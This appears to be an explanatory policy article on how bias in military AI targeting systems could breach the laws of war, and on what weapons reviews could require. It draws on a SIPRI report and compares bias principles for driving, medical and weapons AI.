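The Pentagon is preparing to field many more autonomous systems. A new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a section of the 2026 defence act on notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's review. A later Senate bill would require reports on incidents and safety tests.

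### What bias means in targeting

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, defines bias as an unintended, systematic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. A weapon designed to prioritise enemy tanks over lorries is not biased in this sense. The report traces bias to three sources.

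Bias can come from society, from developers and from the way a system is used. Some groups, such as people with disabilities, seldom appear in the images and records from which developers build their datasets. Developers can add bias when they choose the labels and the indirect signs, or proxies, that represent a target. The population and the fighting also change during a war, so a system's training data gradually stop matching the conditions where it operates.

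These sources can produce two dangerous errors. The system can misclassify a civilian as a fighter, or fail to detect that a civilian is there. Each error relates to a different rule of war.

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Suppose a system looks for men who move in groups with guns. In each of two districts, 100 of 10,000 men are fighters, and the system flags 90 of those fighters. In the second district, hunting is common and men celebrate weddings with gunfire.

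| | Ordinary district | Hunting district |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Share of civilian men flagged | 2% | 6% |
| Civilian men flagged | 198 | 594 |
| Share of flagged men who are civilians | 69% | 87% |

A person who checks each flagged man would reduce these errors, but perhaps not equally, because he may make some of the same mistakes as the machine, just as a monitor that uses the same camera may. If he also regards groups of armed men as suspicious, he might catch 90% of the mistakes in the ordinary district and only 70% in the hunting district. That would leave 20 civilians wrongly flagged in the first and 178 in the second, so the disparity would grow from three times to nine times.

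The principle of distinction also protects people who surrender. SIPRI's experts considered an armed drone trained to hold its fire when someone raises both arms. People in some cultures surrender in other ways, and a fighter with a wounded arm may be unable to raise both arms. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon that cannot recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

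The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. A commander relying on software that undercounts civilians would underestimate that harm. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a war. Suppose the software misses 5% of people without disabilities and 40% of those with them. In a town of 1,000 people, a rise from 16% to 30% would increase the number missed from 106 to 155, even though the software has not changed.

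The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and spare civilians. SIPRI argues that this duty can begin with the choice of training data, and that negligence can be enough to breach it. A developer who never tests for bias is therefore still responsible if a reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

Speed makes verification harder. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Checking each for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours, so several teams would have had to work in parallel or begin before the war. Early in the war, the US also struck a girls' school that was reportedly listed as a military facility in outdated data. That account does not establish that AI selected the school. But only a check against recent information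 can catch such an error, whether a person or an AI selects the target.

The law does not clearly prohibit unequal error rates by themselves. A rule against "adverse distinction" forbids discrimination against prisoners and others in a party's power, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it applies to attacks. SIPRI based its analysis on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The analysis is good evidence of how bias could lead to violations of the law, but it does not measure how often this has happened.

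### What a weapons review could demand

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The US has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. For a weapon that selects people as targets, reviewers could demand:

- a list of every sign the developers chose to represent a target, with the reasons for each
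- rates of mistaken and missed civilians for each relevant group and region, with the number of people tested
- trials with people who surrender in different ways or act as if they were wounded
- tests of whether operators reject wrong recommendations at the speed of real operations
- the places, times and targets for which the approval holds, and the changes that would end it

Suppose reviewers wanted to show an error rate of at most 1% for each of ten ways of surrendering, in each of four combinations of light and weather. By the rule of three, they would need 300 staged surrenders without an error for each of the 40 cases, or 12,000 in total. The volunteers in these tests would not be frightened, injured or hiding behind rubble, as people surrendering in combat might be.

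Combat could supply more realistic data, but attackers often never learn whom they killed. If their records count every dead man as a fighter unless proven otherwise, a system tested against those records will look accurate however many civilians it selects. The labels are wrong, as they were when hospitals used cost as a measure of illness. Enemies also change their behaviour. If fighters learn that raising their arms stops the weapon, some may pretend to surrender. This is illegal, but it would make earlier tests a poor guide to how the system will perform.

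Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking what evidence there is. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and armed forces have a sound reason to withhold some details. An enemy who knew which signs a weapon uses to identify targets could avoid it or direct it at someone else. But this does not justify hiding whether a review took place, which groups the tests covered or how many weapons failed. Assessors with security clearance could examine the rest and report to a legislature, provided the armed forces could not choose or dismiss them.

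### Three principles compared

The table applies the six questions to one principle from each field. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded that authorities should license such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. In 2021 the World Health Organization included "inclusiveness and equity" among its six principles for AI in health. Neither principle binds the American systems in the table, Waymo's cars and the retina system IDx-DR, but there is enough public evidence to judge both systems. The third principle is the Pentagon's on bias, which the table applies to autonomous weapons.

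| Question | Driving: less harm than human drivers | Medicine: inclusiveness and equity | Weapons: minimise unintended bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Fewer people hurt over the same distance | Disease detected equally well in every group | Mistakes about people do not fall more heavily on some groups |
| Metric | Serious crashes per mile | Sensitivity for each group | None public; mistaken and missed civilians per group would fit |
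| Threshold | Below the human rate | 85% overall; none for differences between groups | None public |
| Evidence | 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58 | No significant differences in the trial, but too few patients to rule out a gap of 10 points | None public for any named weapon |
| Who checked | Mostly Waymo and its partners, using data that others can download | An independent centre that diagnosed the patients, and the US regulator | Pentagon officials and lawyers, in private |
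| Consequence of failure | A recall or a suspended permit, but no crash rate triggers either automatically | The regulator can refuse a device, but no set disparity requires it to | Officials can refuse approval or waive the senior review |
| Result | Met for serious crashes where Waymo operates; unproven for deaths alone | Not shown | Outsiders cannot tell |
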